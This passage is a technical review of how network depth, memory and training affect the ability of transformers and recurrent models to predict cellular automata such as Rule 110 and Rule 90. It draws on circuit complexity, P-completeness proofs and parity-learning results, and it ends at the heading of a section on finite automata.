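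Even recall requires some depth. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) reports that a one-layer transformer scored 2% on multi-query recall, and widening it did not help. With two layers, even the smallest transformer solved the task. In the usual solution, the first layer copies each key to the position of its value, and the second looks up the value by that key. A convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens can do the copying, and adding one raised the one-layer transformer's score to 99%. A failure at t = 0 may therefore come from too little depth rather than too little memory, so more depth is worth trying there too.

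### What can look like a lack of memory or depth

Too little training can produce either pattern, because longer strings and longer rollouts take longer to learn. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba learns recall and copying only within a narrow range of learning rates (the step size in training), while transformers learn them across a wide range. Jelassi and colleagues had tried three learning rates for Mamba.

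The copying results of Okpekpe and Orvieto also show that such failures are hard to interpret. A Mamba with 12 layers of width 1,024 scored 0%. Doubling the layers raised the score to 16%, and widening the 12 layers to 1,408 instead raised it to 100%, though both larger models had 150 million parameters. A shortage of memory would not explain this difference if every channel has a state of the same size, because the deeper model would then have about 45% more state than the wider one. Okpekpe and Orvieto attribute the advantage of width to unstable training.

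To check for a training failure, one should tune the learning rate separately for each model, repeat the run with several seeds, and train until accuracy stops rising. Koren and colleagues report the best seed, because one success proves that the model can hold the information. The share of seeds that succeed also helps distinguish a memory limit from a training failure. In Zhang's experiment, runs with far too few slots failed consistently, but at some settings above the threshold, some runs clearly succeeded and others clearly failed, which suggests that training had become the obstacle.

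Unbalanced labels can hide a model's failure or distort how its score changes with t. A model that always answers 1 to four single-cell questions about random rows gets all four right 6.25% of the time at t = 0 and 15.3% of the time after one update of Rule 110. This rate changes again at later steps, so each t needs its own baseline. A simple remedy is to score the model on equal numbers of cells whose correct value is 0 and cells whose correct value is 1.

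If the network has learned only part of the rule, accuracy falls with t much as it would if the network had too few layers. For example, if it gets one of the eight patterns wrong, about one cell in eight is wrong after one update of a random row, and later updates spread these errors to neighbouring cells. The risk is greatest when the network has to infer the rule from examples, as Mamba and LSTM networks must in experiments with hidden rules. Testing each of the eight patterns separately at t = 1 would show which ones the network gets wrong. Another test is to state the rule in the input and see whether accuracy still drops at larger t.

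A model may also have a large enough state but use it badly. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a language model with DeltaNet layers, which overwrite stored items as Gated DeltaNet does but without the fading. When asked to repeat a passage of 4,096 tokens, the model predicted about 50% of them correctly, hardly more than without having seen the passage. It could guess many words from context because it was given the correct preceding tokens at each position. After additional training on copying, the same model with the same state reached 99.8%, but its predictions on ordinary text got worse. If such retraining restores recall while the state stays the same size, then size was not the limit.

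Hybrid models can rely almost entirely on attention for exact recall. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a text, then deleted either the attention cache or the fixed-size state. With only the cache, the models kept 64 to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items. With only the state, they scored zero even on very short lists, though they still largely followed an earlier instruction to answer in a particular language. The state could easily hold a few items, so its size cannot explain the failure on short lists.

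Deleting half of a model's memory creates a situation that did not occur in training, which may account for some of the drop in performance. To address this, Afendulev and colleagues combined the cache from one text with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model took the fact from the first text and the language from the second. A hybrid that always has its cache during training gets little practice storing exact items in its state, so a fair test of memory also requires erasing the cache during training, as Lee and colleagues did.

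## Rule 110 in theory: how few layers t steps can need

If a network receives the whole starting row as input, memory is not an obstacle. Any explicit set of weights that computes t steps then gives an upper limit on the number of layers needed. Lower limits are harder to prove, because the proof has to rule out every possible setting of the weights in a shallower network. There is a lower limit for Rule 110 from complexity theory, but it depends on an unproved assumption and applies only when the length of the row grows without bound.

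### One layer per step

With one cell at each position and one update per layer, attention has to fetch the left and right neighbours, l and r, of a cell with value c, which it can do by position number. Each position has its number as its key and its cell as its value, so a query for i − 1 best matches the left neighbour of position i. A second head does the same with i + 1. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses heads of this kind in a proof about other problems. It assumes that a head puts all its weight on the best match, which real attention only approximates.

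The feed-forward part then looks up the new value in the eight-row table. Each of its hidden units computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with 0 (the ReLU function). One unit can detect one row of the table: ReLU(l − c + r − 1) is 1 for the pattern 101 and 0 for the other seven. Adding up the units for the five patterns that lead to a 1 gives the new value. This recipe works for any table and takes at most one hidden unit per row. Rule 110 also has a shorter formula:

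$$c_{\text{new}} = c + r - \mathrm{ReLU}(c + r - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(l + c + r - 2)$$

The first three terms add up to 1 if c or r is 1, and the last term subtracts 1 if all three cells are 1. A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received, which already contains c. The layer therefore only has to compute the other three terms, which takes three hidden units.

All t layers can have the same weights, so a single layer repeated t times works just as well. On a long row, computing one cell at step t takes t² applications of the table, or 1,024 for t = 32, but the network needs only 32 rounds because it can update all the cells at once. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* generalizes this count to a grid with d dimensions, where simulation takes about $t^{d+1}$ operations on a serial computer and about t on a parallel one.

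Causal attention lets a position read only itself and earlier positions, so a cell cannot read its right neighbour. On a long row, each layer can instead shift the values one position to the right. Position i reads positions i − 2, i − 1 and i, and computes the new value of the middle cell, so after t layers it holds cell i − t. This still takes one layer per step, but the input needs t spare positions at the end.

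On a ring the shift fails, because the first cell's left neighbour is the last token, which only the last position can read under causal attention. In the experiment of Lee and colleagues, which had 24 cells per string and no spare positions, the last position therefore has to do most of the computation alone. One or two layers can copy all 24 bits into separate entries of its vector. The feed-forward part can then update the whole ring inside that vector, using 3 × 24 = 72 hidden units per step. Causal attention adds a layer or two at the start and requires some extra width, but each further step still takes one layer.

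### Fewer layers, larger tables

A layer that performs s steps at once needs a lookup table of $2^{2s+1}$ rows. The comparison below assumes t = 32, attention in both directions, and one hidden unit per row of the lookup table. The last column gives the total number of feed-forward weights in the stack for vectors of 256 numbers, the width Lee and colleagues used.

| Steps per layer | Cells to fetch | Rows in the table | Layers for t = 32 | Feed-forward weights |
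|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 32 | 131,072 |
| 4 | 9 | 512 | 8 | 2.1 million |
| 8 | 17 | 131,072 | 4 | 268 million |
| All 32, on a ring of 24 cells | 24 | 16,777,216 | 1 | 8.6 billion |

Cutting the depth from 32 layers to 4 multiplies the number of weights by about 2,000. The construction in the last row of the table works for any t, because the state of a 24-cell ring at any step depends only on its 24 starting bits. With enough width, a network could predict step 1,000,000 with a single lookup. The model of Lee and colleagues has roughly three million parameters, which is too few even for the four-layer version.

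With causal attention, the tables have to cover all 24 cells inside one vector. Two steps per layer then take up to 24 × 32 = 768 hidden units, and three steps take up to 3,072. If the hidden layer is four times as wide as the vectors, as in the original transformer, it has 1,024 units, enough for two steps per layer but not for three. Computing 32 steps this way needs 16 layers, plus one or two to collect the bits. The four-pass model of Lee and colleagues sent each string through 16 layers, barely the depth this method requires, which may help explain why it remained far from solving the task.

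The table sizes above are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, because many rows are redundant and a trained network could use a smaller table. In the two-step table for Rule 110, for example, the leftmost of the five cells matters only if the other four are 1101. In the other 15 cases, the result is the same whether that cell is 0 or 1, so 17 rows can replace the 32.

On longer rows the method saves relatively little depth. A table with R rows covers (log₂ R − 1)/2 steps, so t steps take

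$$\frac{2t}{\log_2 R - 1}$$

layers, and each additional step per layer makes the table four times as large. If a row has n cells and we allow n² table rows, the depth comes to roughly t / log₂ n. For a row of 1,000 cells that is about a tenth of t, at the price of a million table rows.

### TC0, NC and P

Whether a network of reasonable size can do much better is a question in complexity theory, where it is studied for circuits. A circuit is a set of simple gates wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit takes inputs of one length n, so handling all lengths requires a family of circuits, one for each n. The family has polynomial size if the number of gates in the circuit for length n stays below some fixed power of n.

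| Class | Which problems it contains |
|---|---|
| TC0 | Those that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, with gates that count |
| NC | Those that circuits of polynomial size can solve with a depth of at most some power of log n |
| P | Those that an ordinary serial computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n |

A counting gate in TC0 takes any number of inputs and tests whether at least k of them, or at most k, are 1. A single program with little memory must also be able to write out every circuit in a family. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) explain in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that without this condition, called uniformity, a family could have the answers to undecidable problems wired into it.

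TC0 is contained in NC, which is contained in P. Wolfram Science lists integer multiplication, division, determinants and the prediction of additive automata such as Rule 90 among the problems in NC. Researchers widely believe that P contains problems outside NC, which no parallel computer of polynomial size could solve in polylogarithmic time.

### Why a fixed-depth transformer lies in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. On an input of n tokens, each of its numbers may have at most a constant times log n bits. This is close to practice, since 16 bits are enough to number 65,536 positions. The limit matters because a single number of unlimited precision could encode the entire input. Earlier theorists who concluded that transformers can compute anything a Turing machine can had assumed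 infinite precision.

The proof uses lookup tables again. A function of c log₂ n bits has a table with $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ rows, which is polynomial in n. A circuit of depth 3 can compute any such function, with NOT gates for the input bits, an AND gate for each row and an OR gate for each output bit. Merrill and Sabharwal then translate each transformer layer as follows, where a is the depth of a circuit that adds n short numbers:

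1. Tables compute the attention score of every pair of positions at once (depth 3).
2. Each position adds up its n scores (depth a).
3. Tables divide each score by that total and multiply it by the other position's vector (depth 3).
4. Each position adds up the n results (depth a).
5. A table applies the feed-forward part (depth 3).

Only the additions need counting gates, which keep a constant however large n gets. With a depth of 3 for the initial embedding of the tokens, a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

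$$3 + (9 + 2a)\,d$$

For four layers this is 39 + 8a, whether the input has 24 tokens or 24 million.

Liu and colleagues cite matching results for other fixed-depth networks, including state-space models with linear updates. The Gated DeltaNet layers in the Rule 110 experiment may go slightly beyond TC0. Their update multiplies the old state by a matrix that depends on the current token, so the state after n tokens involves a product of up to n different matrices. But multiplying those matrices in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes only about log₂ n rounds, which keeps these layers within NC in exact arithmetic.

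These results concern a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers. The theorem does not cover a model that takes its own written steps as input, or one that repeats its layers more often for longer inputs.

### How Rule 110 can run any program

A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem in P.

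Neary (2008), in *Small universal Turing machines*, defines the prediction problem for Rule 110 as deciding, from a starting row, a cell's number, and t, whether that cell is 1 at step t. The input contains t in unary, as t tally marks. If t were in binary, 20 digits could specify a million steps, and simulating them one by one would take time exponential in the length of the input. With tally marks, a Turing machine that sweeps back and forth across the row needs on the order of t² steps, so the problem is in P.

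To prove that it is P-complete, one has to make Rule 110 run arbitrary programs. In 2004 Cook, in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, proved that this is possible, as Stephen Wolfram had conjectured in 1985. Cook's construction relies on a very simple machine, the cyclic tag system. It consists of a string of bits and a circular list of words. In each step it deletes the first bit of the string. If that bit was a 1, it also appends the current word to the end. Either way it then moves on to the next word in the list. Neary gives an example with the words 001, 01 and 11:

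```
string   current word
011      001
11       01
101      11
0111     001
111      01
```

Rule 110 can simulate this machine with gliders, small patterns that travel across a repeating background and change when they collide. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how groups of gliders represent the bits and the words. The starting row has the string in the middle, repeated copies of the list of words on the right, and another repeating pattern on the left. The gliders in the left pattern turn newly appended bits into a fixed part of the string.

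Cook's proof did not yet make prediction P-complete, because the translation from Turing machines was too slow. It had three links:

Turing machine → 2-tag system → cyclic tag system → Rule 110

A 2-tag system is a similar string-rewriting machine. The known way of running a Turing machine on one wrote the tape in unary, which made it exponentially slow. T steps of the Turing machine could become something like $2^T$ updates of Rule 110. A shortcut that reduced those updates to their logarithm would still take T rounds, as many as the Turing machine took. Such a shortcut would not speed up other computations, so Cook's proof gave no reason to think it impossible. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) makes the more general point that, under a standard assumption, some automata can carry out any computation but not efficiently.

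Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, replaced the slow link. They inserted a Turing machine with a circular tape whose head moves only clockwise, and every link of the new chain takes polynomial time. Cook later called the result surprising. In the 2008 thesis, Neary dropped the clockwise machine too:

Turing machine → cyclic tag system → Rule 110

A cyclic tag system reads its string only from front to back, so it cannot go straight to the tape cell under the Turing machine's head. Neary encodes each tape symbol as a long run of 0s with a single 1 in it. Each 0 advances the system's list of words by one, and the 1 appends the word the list has reached, so the position of the 1 determines which word is appended. To find the symbol under the head, the system goes through the string repeatedly and marks every other unmarked symbol until only the right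 one remains unmarked. For a given Turing machine, simulating T steps takes on the order of T² log T steps of the cyclic tag system. Rule 110 runs cyclic tag systems in linear time, according to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007).

The repeating side patterns need only about as many copies as there are steps to simulate, so a finite starting row is enough. Rule 110 is the simplest automaton known to have a P-complete prediction problem, according to *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011). Among one-dimensional automata in which each cell reads only its two neighbours, the simplest previously known example had four states.

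### What follows if P and NC differ

If a fixed-depth transformer with limited precision could predict Rule 110 correctly for every row and every t, Rule 110 prediction would be in TC0, and therefore in NC. Every problem in P can be translated into Rule 110 prediction with little computation, so every problem in P would be in NC too. Therefore, if P ≠ NC, no such transformer exists. Under the same assumption, a polynomial-size network would also fail if its depth grew as log t or any fixed power of log t.

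For fixed depth, it is enough to assume the weaker claim that some problems in P require more than O(log n) bits of memory. O(log n) bits are enough to solve every problem in TC0 and to compute Neary's translation.

The conclusion leaves a wide gap between the upper and lower limits. It rules out a depth of (log t)² but not √t, let alone proves that depth must grow in proportion to t. The best construction above needs about t / log₂ n layers. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* shows, under a stronger assumption, that predicting lattice gases (automata that imitate colliding particles) takes a parallel computer at least about √t steps.

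A rough argument suggests something similar for Rule 110. Neary's translation turns T steps of a Turing machine into roughly T² log T updates. If a network could perform t updates in $t^{0.4}$ layers, it could run T steps of any single-tape Turing machine in about $T^{0.8}$ layers. That would be a remarkable general speed-up, but P ≠ NC alone does not rule it out.

None of this applies directly to a ring of 24 cells. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their limits concern sufficiently long inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when n is small. A ring of 24 cells also has only 16,777,216 possible states, so it must return to an earlier state within that many steps, and every row after that repeats an earlier one. The depth it requires therefore cannot keep growing with t. In Neary's proof, by contrast, the starting row gets longer as t grows.

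The proof also uses specially constructed rows. By Neary's formula, the cyclic tag system for a two-state Turing machine has 482 words and uses 482 bits to encode each tape symbol, and each bit is a group of gliders in Rule 110. A ring of 24 cells fits only one copy of the 14-cell background, with 10 cells left over. P-completeness means that some rows are hard to predict, but random 24-bit strings may not be among them.

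For Lee and colleagues' model, the table sizes are more informative than P-completeness. A network of that size cannot store the eight-step table unless the table is extremely redundant, whether or not P equals NC.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC (which they define with counting gates and write as TC). They assume that P contains such problems and hypothesise that predicting cellular automata, simulating many moving bodies, making sequential decisions and answering mathematical questions are among them. Under that assumption, the result of Neary and Woods implies that predicting Rule 110 is inherently serial. But Liu and colleagues argue from Turing-completeness alone that computing a later row "requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts". Turing-completeness is not enough to show this, as Cook's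 slow translation illustrates. Modest shortcuts also exist, since a layer with a larger table can perform several steps at once. By their definition, a problem that took √t layers would still count as inherently serial.

They list recurrent networks, repeated layers and written steps as ways around the limit, but not diffusion models, which generate an output by refining random noise over many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network inside a diffusion model is in TC0, the whole model is also in TC0, even with infinitely many steps, so running a network many times does not by itself guarantee more useful depth.

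### The assumption in December 2026

Nobody has proved that P and NC differ, or even that P contains a problem outside TC0. *Efficient adversaries* (November 2026) still describes lower bounds for circuits that compute explicit functions as a central open problem. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes that any proof that a problem lies outside TC0 would immediately give a limit on transformers.

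One such limit is already known, but for a much harder problem, computing the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is a sum of products like the determinant, but without the minus signs. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that a strictly uniform version of TC0 does not contain this problem. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) places fixed-depth transformers of limited precision in that class, which implies, without any unproven assumption, that they cannot compute the permanent. But computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, and probably far harder than anything in P, so this does not settle the case of Rule 110.

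In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which means that a polynomial number of additions and multiplications cannot compute the permanent. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in his blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, because circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than circuits that work on bits. The closest counterpart for bits would be that circuits of polynomial size and depth about (log n)² cannot count the solutions of NP problems, but even that does not follow from VP ≠ VNP.

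The same restriction applies to another result from that week, OpenAI's proof that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is 9/4. The lower bound is about arithmetic circuits, as Bill Gasarch notes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Fortnow writes that there are no good approaches to the related question of P versus NP. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show, among other things, that every possible set of neural-network weights fails on some problem in NP. Proving that P ≠ NC is hard for much the same reason, though it requires ruling out only shallow circuits.

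The argument about Rule 110 does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not make problems in P easier to parallelise. But the refutation weakens the case for trusting such assumptions in general. Many researchers relied on the hypothesis because decades of work had found no faster algorithm, and the belief that P ≠ NC rests on much the same kind of evidence.

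## Rule 90, where a long rollout needs few layers

Rule 90 has the same two states and radius as Rule 110, but a single transformer layer can predict it 32 steps ahead. A cell's new value is the exclusive-or (XOR) of its two neighbours, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A random row keeps looking random however long the automaton runs, but a short formula gives the row after any number of steps t. We therefore can't infer from the rollout length alone how much of the computation must be sequential.

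### A formula for any number of steps

XOR works like addition with 1 + 1 = 0, so a value that appears twice in a sum cancels. Let $x_i$ be the starting value of cell i. After one step, the cell's left neighbour holds $x_{i-2} \oplus x_i$ and its right neighbour holds $x_i \oplus x_{i+2}$. After two steps, cell i holds the XOR of these, which is $x_{i-2} \oplus x_{i+2}$ because $x_i$ appears twice.

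For longer rollouts we can count routes. Each step passes a cell's value to both neighbours, so a starting value can reach cell i by several routes, each a sequence of t moves to the left or right. From cell i − t + 2j, a route needs j moves to the left and t − j to the right, and there are C(t, j) orders in which to make them. If that number is even, the contributions cancel. If it is odd, one remains:

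$$x_i^{(t)} = \bigoplus_{j\,:\;C(t,j)\ \text{odd}} x_{i-t+2j}$$

The numbers C(t, j) form row t of Pascal's triangle. C(t, j) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary position where j has a 1. Row t therefore contains $2^m$ odd numbers, where m is the number of 1s in the binary form of t. Row 31 (binary 11111) has 32 odd numbers, and row 32 (binary 100000) has two.

Moore's *Quasi-Linear Cellular Automata* (1997) reviews this method for additive automata, in which each new cell is a sum of old ones. If the addition is modulo a prime p, then p steps have the same effect as one step in which each cell's neighbours are p times as far away. For Rule 90, p is 2, so 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps equal one step with neighbours that many places away. We can cover 31 steps in five jumps, of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and 32 steps in one. The number of jumps is never more than about log₂ t. Moore concludes that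 a parallel computer needs time proportional to log t, and a serial computer needs about t operations instead of the t² of a full simulation.

### Thirty-two steps are easier than 31

At t = 32, only the first and last numbers in the row of Pascal's triangle are odd, so a cell's value is the XOR of the initial cells 32 places to its left and right. On a ring of 24 cells, moving 32 places is the same as moving eight, so these are the cells eight places to either side.

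At t = 31 all 32 numbers in the row are odd, so contributions come from distances −31, −29 and so on up to 31. The ring has only 12 cells at odd distances, so several contributions fall on the same cell. Eight cells receive three each, which reduce to one under XOR, and the other four receive two each, which cancel. The result is the XOR of the eight cells that lie 1, 3, 5 and 7 places to either side. At the next step, the left and right neighbours each depend on eight cells, and the seven they share cancel, leaving the XOR of just two cells.

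From step 4 on, rows on this ring repeat every eight steps:

| Steps t | Distance of the cells that matter, on each side | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 12, 20, 28, … | 4 | 2 |
| 5, 13, 21, 29, … | 3, 5 | 4 |
| 6, 14, 22, 30, … | 2, 6 | 4 |
| 7, 15, 23, 31, … | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 8 |
| 8, 16, 24, 32, … | 8 | 2 |
| 9, 17, 25, 33, … | 7, 9 | 4 |
| 10, 18, 26, 34, … | 6, 10 | 4 |
| 11, 19, 27, 35, … | 5, 7, 9, 11 | 8 |

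Step 1,000,000 belongs in the same line as step 32 because both are multiples of 8. According to *Classification of Complex Systems Based on Transients* (2020), the number of steps before Rule 90 starts to repeat depends on the largest power of 2 that divides the size of the ring. For a ring of 24 cells, that power is 8.

For t = 32, two attention heads can fetch the two cells and one hidden unit can help combine them, since the XOR of a and b is a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1). With the only general method given above, computing 32 steps of Rule 110 in one layer takes a table of 16.8 million rows. The memory load also differs. If Lee and colleagues had used Rule 90 in their experiment, the first cell at step 32 would have been the XOR of the 9th and 17th bits of each string, and the model could have ignored the other 22.

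### Parity is shallow but hard to learn

The XOR of many bits is their parity, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. On a long row, a cell's value after 31 steps of Rule 90 is the parity of 32 starting cells, and its value after 1,023 steps is the parity of 1,024.

A circuit with counting gates can compute parity in depth 3 for any number of bits n. For each odd k up to n, one gate tests whether at least k bits are 1 and another tests whether at most k are. An AND gate on each pair outputs 1 if exactly k bits are 1, and a final OR gate combines the results. Eight bits take eight counting gates, four AND gates and one OR gate. Rule 90 is therefore in TC0 for every t.

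Transformers can also compute parity with a fixed number of layers. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that two layers are the minimum for computing it at all input lengths. They also construct a four-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention that works with or without causal masking. On a ring of fixed size, one layer is enough, because attention can average the relevant cells and a wide enough feed-forward part can compute their parity from the average. For the eight cells at t = 31, this takes eight hidden units.

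Even when a task needs few layers, a transformer can fail to learn it in training. Altabaa and colleagues trained causal transformers with four layers and vectors of 256 numbers, the same depth and width as the model in the Rule 110 experiment. On strings of eight bits, with 65,536 training examples, the five runs reached between 49.7% and 59.1% accuracy on the training data itself. There are only 256 strings of that length, so the models could have fit the training data by memorising the answer for each one.

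Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty of learning parity using average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For parity on n bits this is n, because flipping any bit changes the output. For a majority vote it is on the order of √n, and for a function that returns the first bit it is 1. They prove that if a transformer computes parity on long inputs, almost any tiny random change to its weights causes large errors. Suitable weights exist, but they are isolated points that gradient descent has trouble finding.

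They tested this on inputs of length 4 to 30. The weights that solved parity became more fragile as the inputs got longer, while those for majority and the first bit were orders of magnitude less fragile, and their fragility hardly grew. Some networks did learn parity, and in 39 successful runs at length 25, the error fell suddenly, just as the fragility jumped. These networks were encoders, with attention in both directions, so their success shows that the failure of Altabaa and colleagues' causal models at length 8 is not a general limit on transformers.

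In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that the weights that compute parity for long inputs fill a region of zero volume, so the random weights at the start of training almost surely fall outside it. They call such functions unlearnable. But the same theorem covers the parity of a few fixed bits and the function that returns the first bit, both of which transformers learn at moderate lengths, so we can infer little from it about a ring of 24 cells.

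For a fixed t, each cell's value under Rule 90 is such a parity of a few fixed bits, and the network has to learn which ones. Altabaa and colleagues found that their transformers could learn tasks of this type, but with 64 or more input bits, at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each length. On the 24-cell ring, 32 steps should be much easier to learn than 31, because each cell then depends on two starting cells instead of eight. There are 276 ways to choose two cells out of 24 and 735,471 ways to choose eight. If the starting row is random, partial guesses don't help, because any seven of the eight cells carry no information about the XOR of all eight. A network might well learn step 32 and fail at step 31, although it has more than enough layers for both.

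### Non-linear rules with shortcuts

The formula for Rule 90 relies on superposition, meaning that the XOR of two starting rows evolves into the XOR of their separate results. Rule 110 lacks this property, but some rules without it can still be predicted quickly. Moore calls these rules quasi-linear.

One example uses the quaternions ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k as its eight states, and each new cell is the product of two neighbouring cells. The order of multiplication affects only the sign of the product, as in ij = k and ji = −k. Without the signs, the automaton behaves like two copies of addition modulo 2, which the jumps above can predict. A separate product, which records where swapping two factors would flip the sign, then gives the sign of the answer. Both calculations take parallel time on the order of log t.

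Moore and Pnin, in *Predicting Non-linear Cellular Automata Quickly by Decomposing Them into Linear Ones*, extend this to many more rules, those that multiply neighbouring cells in a solvable group. A group is a set of values with an associative multiplication that can always be undone, and it is solvable if it can be built up from commutative groups in stages. The method predicts the first stage over the whole rollout. Once that history is known, the next stage becomes additive, except that its coefficients vary by cell and by step. To find how strongly one cell influences another 2s steps later, the method combines the influences over two stretches of s steps, so about log₂ t doublings cover a rollout of t steps.

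The depth depends on the type of group and on the gates:

| Automaton | Depth with two-input gates | Depth with gates that add modulo a fixed number |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, such as Rule 90 | order of log t | constant |
| Nilpotent groups, such as the quaternions | order of log t | constant |
| Other solvable groups | order of log² t | order of log t |

Nilpotent groups are the solvable groups closest to being commutative. Counting gates can add modulo a fixed number much as they compute parity, so the first two rows of the table are in TC0. For the third row, these methods give a depth that grows very slowly with t. The smallest group that is not solvable has 60 elements, and Moore and Pnin conjecture that predicting its automaton is P-complete.

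Moore and Pnin also analyse Rule 18, in which a cell becomes 1 only if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Its rows divide into regions that behave additively, separated by defects that wander and annihilate when they meet. A parallel computer can track a single defect in time on the order of log² t. They expect a fast method for Rule 18 to work on average, but in rare cases each collision depends on an earlier one, forming a chain that is hard to parallelise. Their methods did not work for Rules 22, 30 and 110.

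### Choosing a rule for a test of depth

A network with few layers that predicts Rule 90 a thousand steps ahead may have learned the formula, so its success does not show that it can perform a thousand updates. If it fails, the reason may be that parity is hard to learn. A test of depth therefore needs a rule with no known shortcut. Rule 110 is the best elementary candidate because predicting it is P-complete, although this does not guarantee that a random row on a short ring is hard to predict.

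Rule 90 is still useful for comparison because the same network can train on Rule 90 and Rule 110 with the same strings and the same t. If it learns 32 steps of Rule 90 but not of Rule 110, the number of steps alone does not explain the failure. Rule 90 also provides a check on the experiment. On a 24-cell ring, 8 steps and 32 steps of the rule are the same function, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from the training.

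Averages over random rules are harder to interpret. Of the 256 elementary rules, 88 remain if we treat mirror images and versions with 0 and 1 exchanged as the same rule. *Classification of Complex Systems Based on Transients* sorts these by how the time a row takes to start repeating grows with the size of the ring. This time stays bounded for 27 rules and grows logarithmically for 39, so three quarters of the rules settle down quickly. The time grows linearly for eight rules, including Rule 110, and exponentially for six. Rules 60, 90, 105 and 150 form a separate, easily predicted class, and the last four rules alternate between predictable and chaotic behaviour.

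Suppose a test draws all 88 rules equally often, and a network makes only correct predictions for 74 of them and only wrong ones for the 14 with linear or exponential growth. Its average accuracy would be 84%, and increasing t might hardly change that. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) draws its rules uniformly from a pool and reports accuracy on rules not used in training. Such a score measures how well a model predicts unfamiliar rules, but not how many sequential updates it can perform.

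Grouping results by class of rule helps only if the classes reflect how much sequential work the rules require. Many experiments use Stephen Wolfram's four classes, which describe whether random starting rows become uniform, periodic, chaotic or complex. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that language models are less accurate on rules in the higher classes. But Rule 90 and Rule 30 are both in the chaotic class, and only Rule 90 has a known shortcut.

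*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) compared three rules under the same training settings and output length. Small transformers learned Rule 110 quickly. Rule 90 took longer, and very large training sets slowed it down further. Rule 150, the XOR of a cell and both its neighbours, remained difficult throughout the training budget. Because the networks output the whole trajectory, they could compute each row from the one before, so the comparison mainly measures how easily a network learns the rule itself.

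The order is the reverse of what complexity theory would suggest for long rollouts. According to So and colleagues, this is because the rules differ in how well a cell's next value can be predicted from only some of the three cells that can affect it. Under Rule 110, five of the eight patterns give a 1, and if the right neighbour is 1, the chance of a 1 rises from 5/8 to 3/4. Under Rule 90, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the next value, and under Rule 150 even knowing two of the three cells doesn't help. Small training sets contain accidental imbalances that make such partial information useful for Rule 90, and larger sets even them out. When So and colleagues added imbalances on purpose, the networks learned Rule 90 faster, even though the test rows remained uniformly random.

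## Finite automata and link-following, where steps can be combined in pairs

A finite automaton is always in one of a fixed set of states and updates its state each time it reads an input symbol. A cellular automaton gets a starting row and then runs without further input. A number of layers proportional to log T is enough to track any finite automaton through T symbols, even though each state depends on the one before, just as each row does in Rule 110.

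### Eight steps in three rounds

Suppose a ball lies under one of three cups. The state is the ball's position. Input a swaps cups 1 and 2, and input b swaps cups 2 and 3. Each input is a map that assigns a new position to every old one. We can write a as 213, because a ball at 1 moves to 2, a ball at 2 moves to 1, and a ball at 3 stays there. In the same way, b is 132. Doing a and then b gives another map, 312, which we can work out without knowing where the ball is.

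We can therefore combine later inputs before we know the result of the earlier ones. Eight inputs take three rounds:

```
inputs     a    b    a    b    b    a    b    b
maps      213  132  213  132  132  213  132  132
round 1     312       312       231       123
round 2          231                 231
round 3                    312
```

The final map, 312, means that a ball starting at 1 ends at 3, one starting at 2 ends at 1, and one starting at 3 ends at 2. The method uses seven compositions, the same number as combining the maps from left to right, but all the compositions in a round can happen at once. The maps need not be reversible. For example, an instruction to put the ball under cup 1, wherever it was before, is the map 111.

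A transformer can do this with one input per position. In the first layer, each position fetches the map of the position before it and combines it with its own. In the next layer it fetches from two positions back, then from four, so after m layers it holds the combined map of the last $2^m$ inputs. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that this works for every finite automaton, with a hidden layer whose width grows as the square of the number of states. Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* to automata whose maps are matrices of real numbers, which are combined by multiplication.

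### Why pairing does not help with Rule 110

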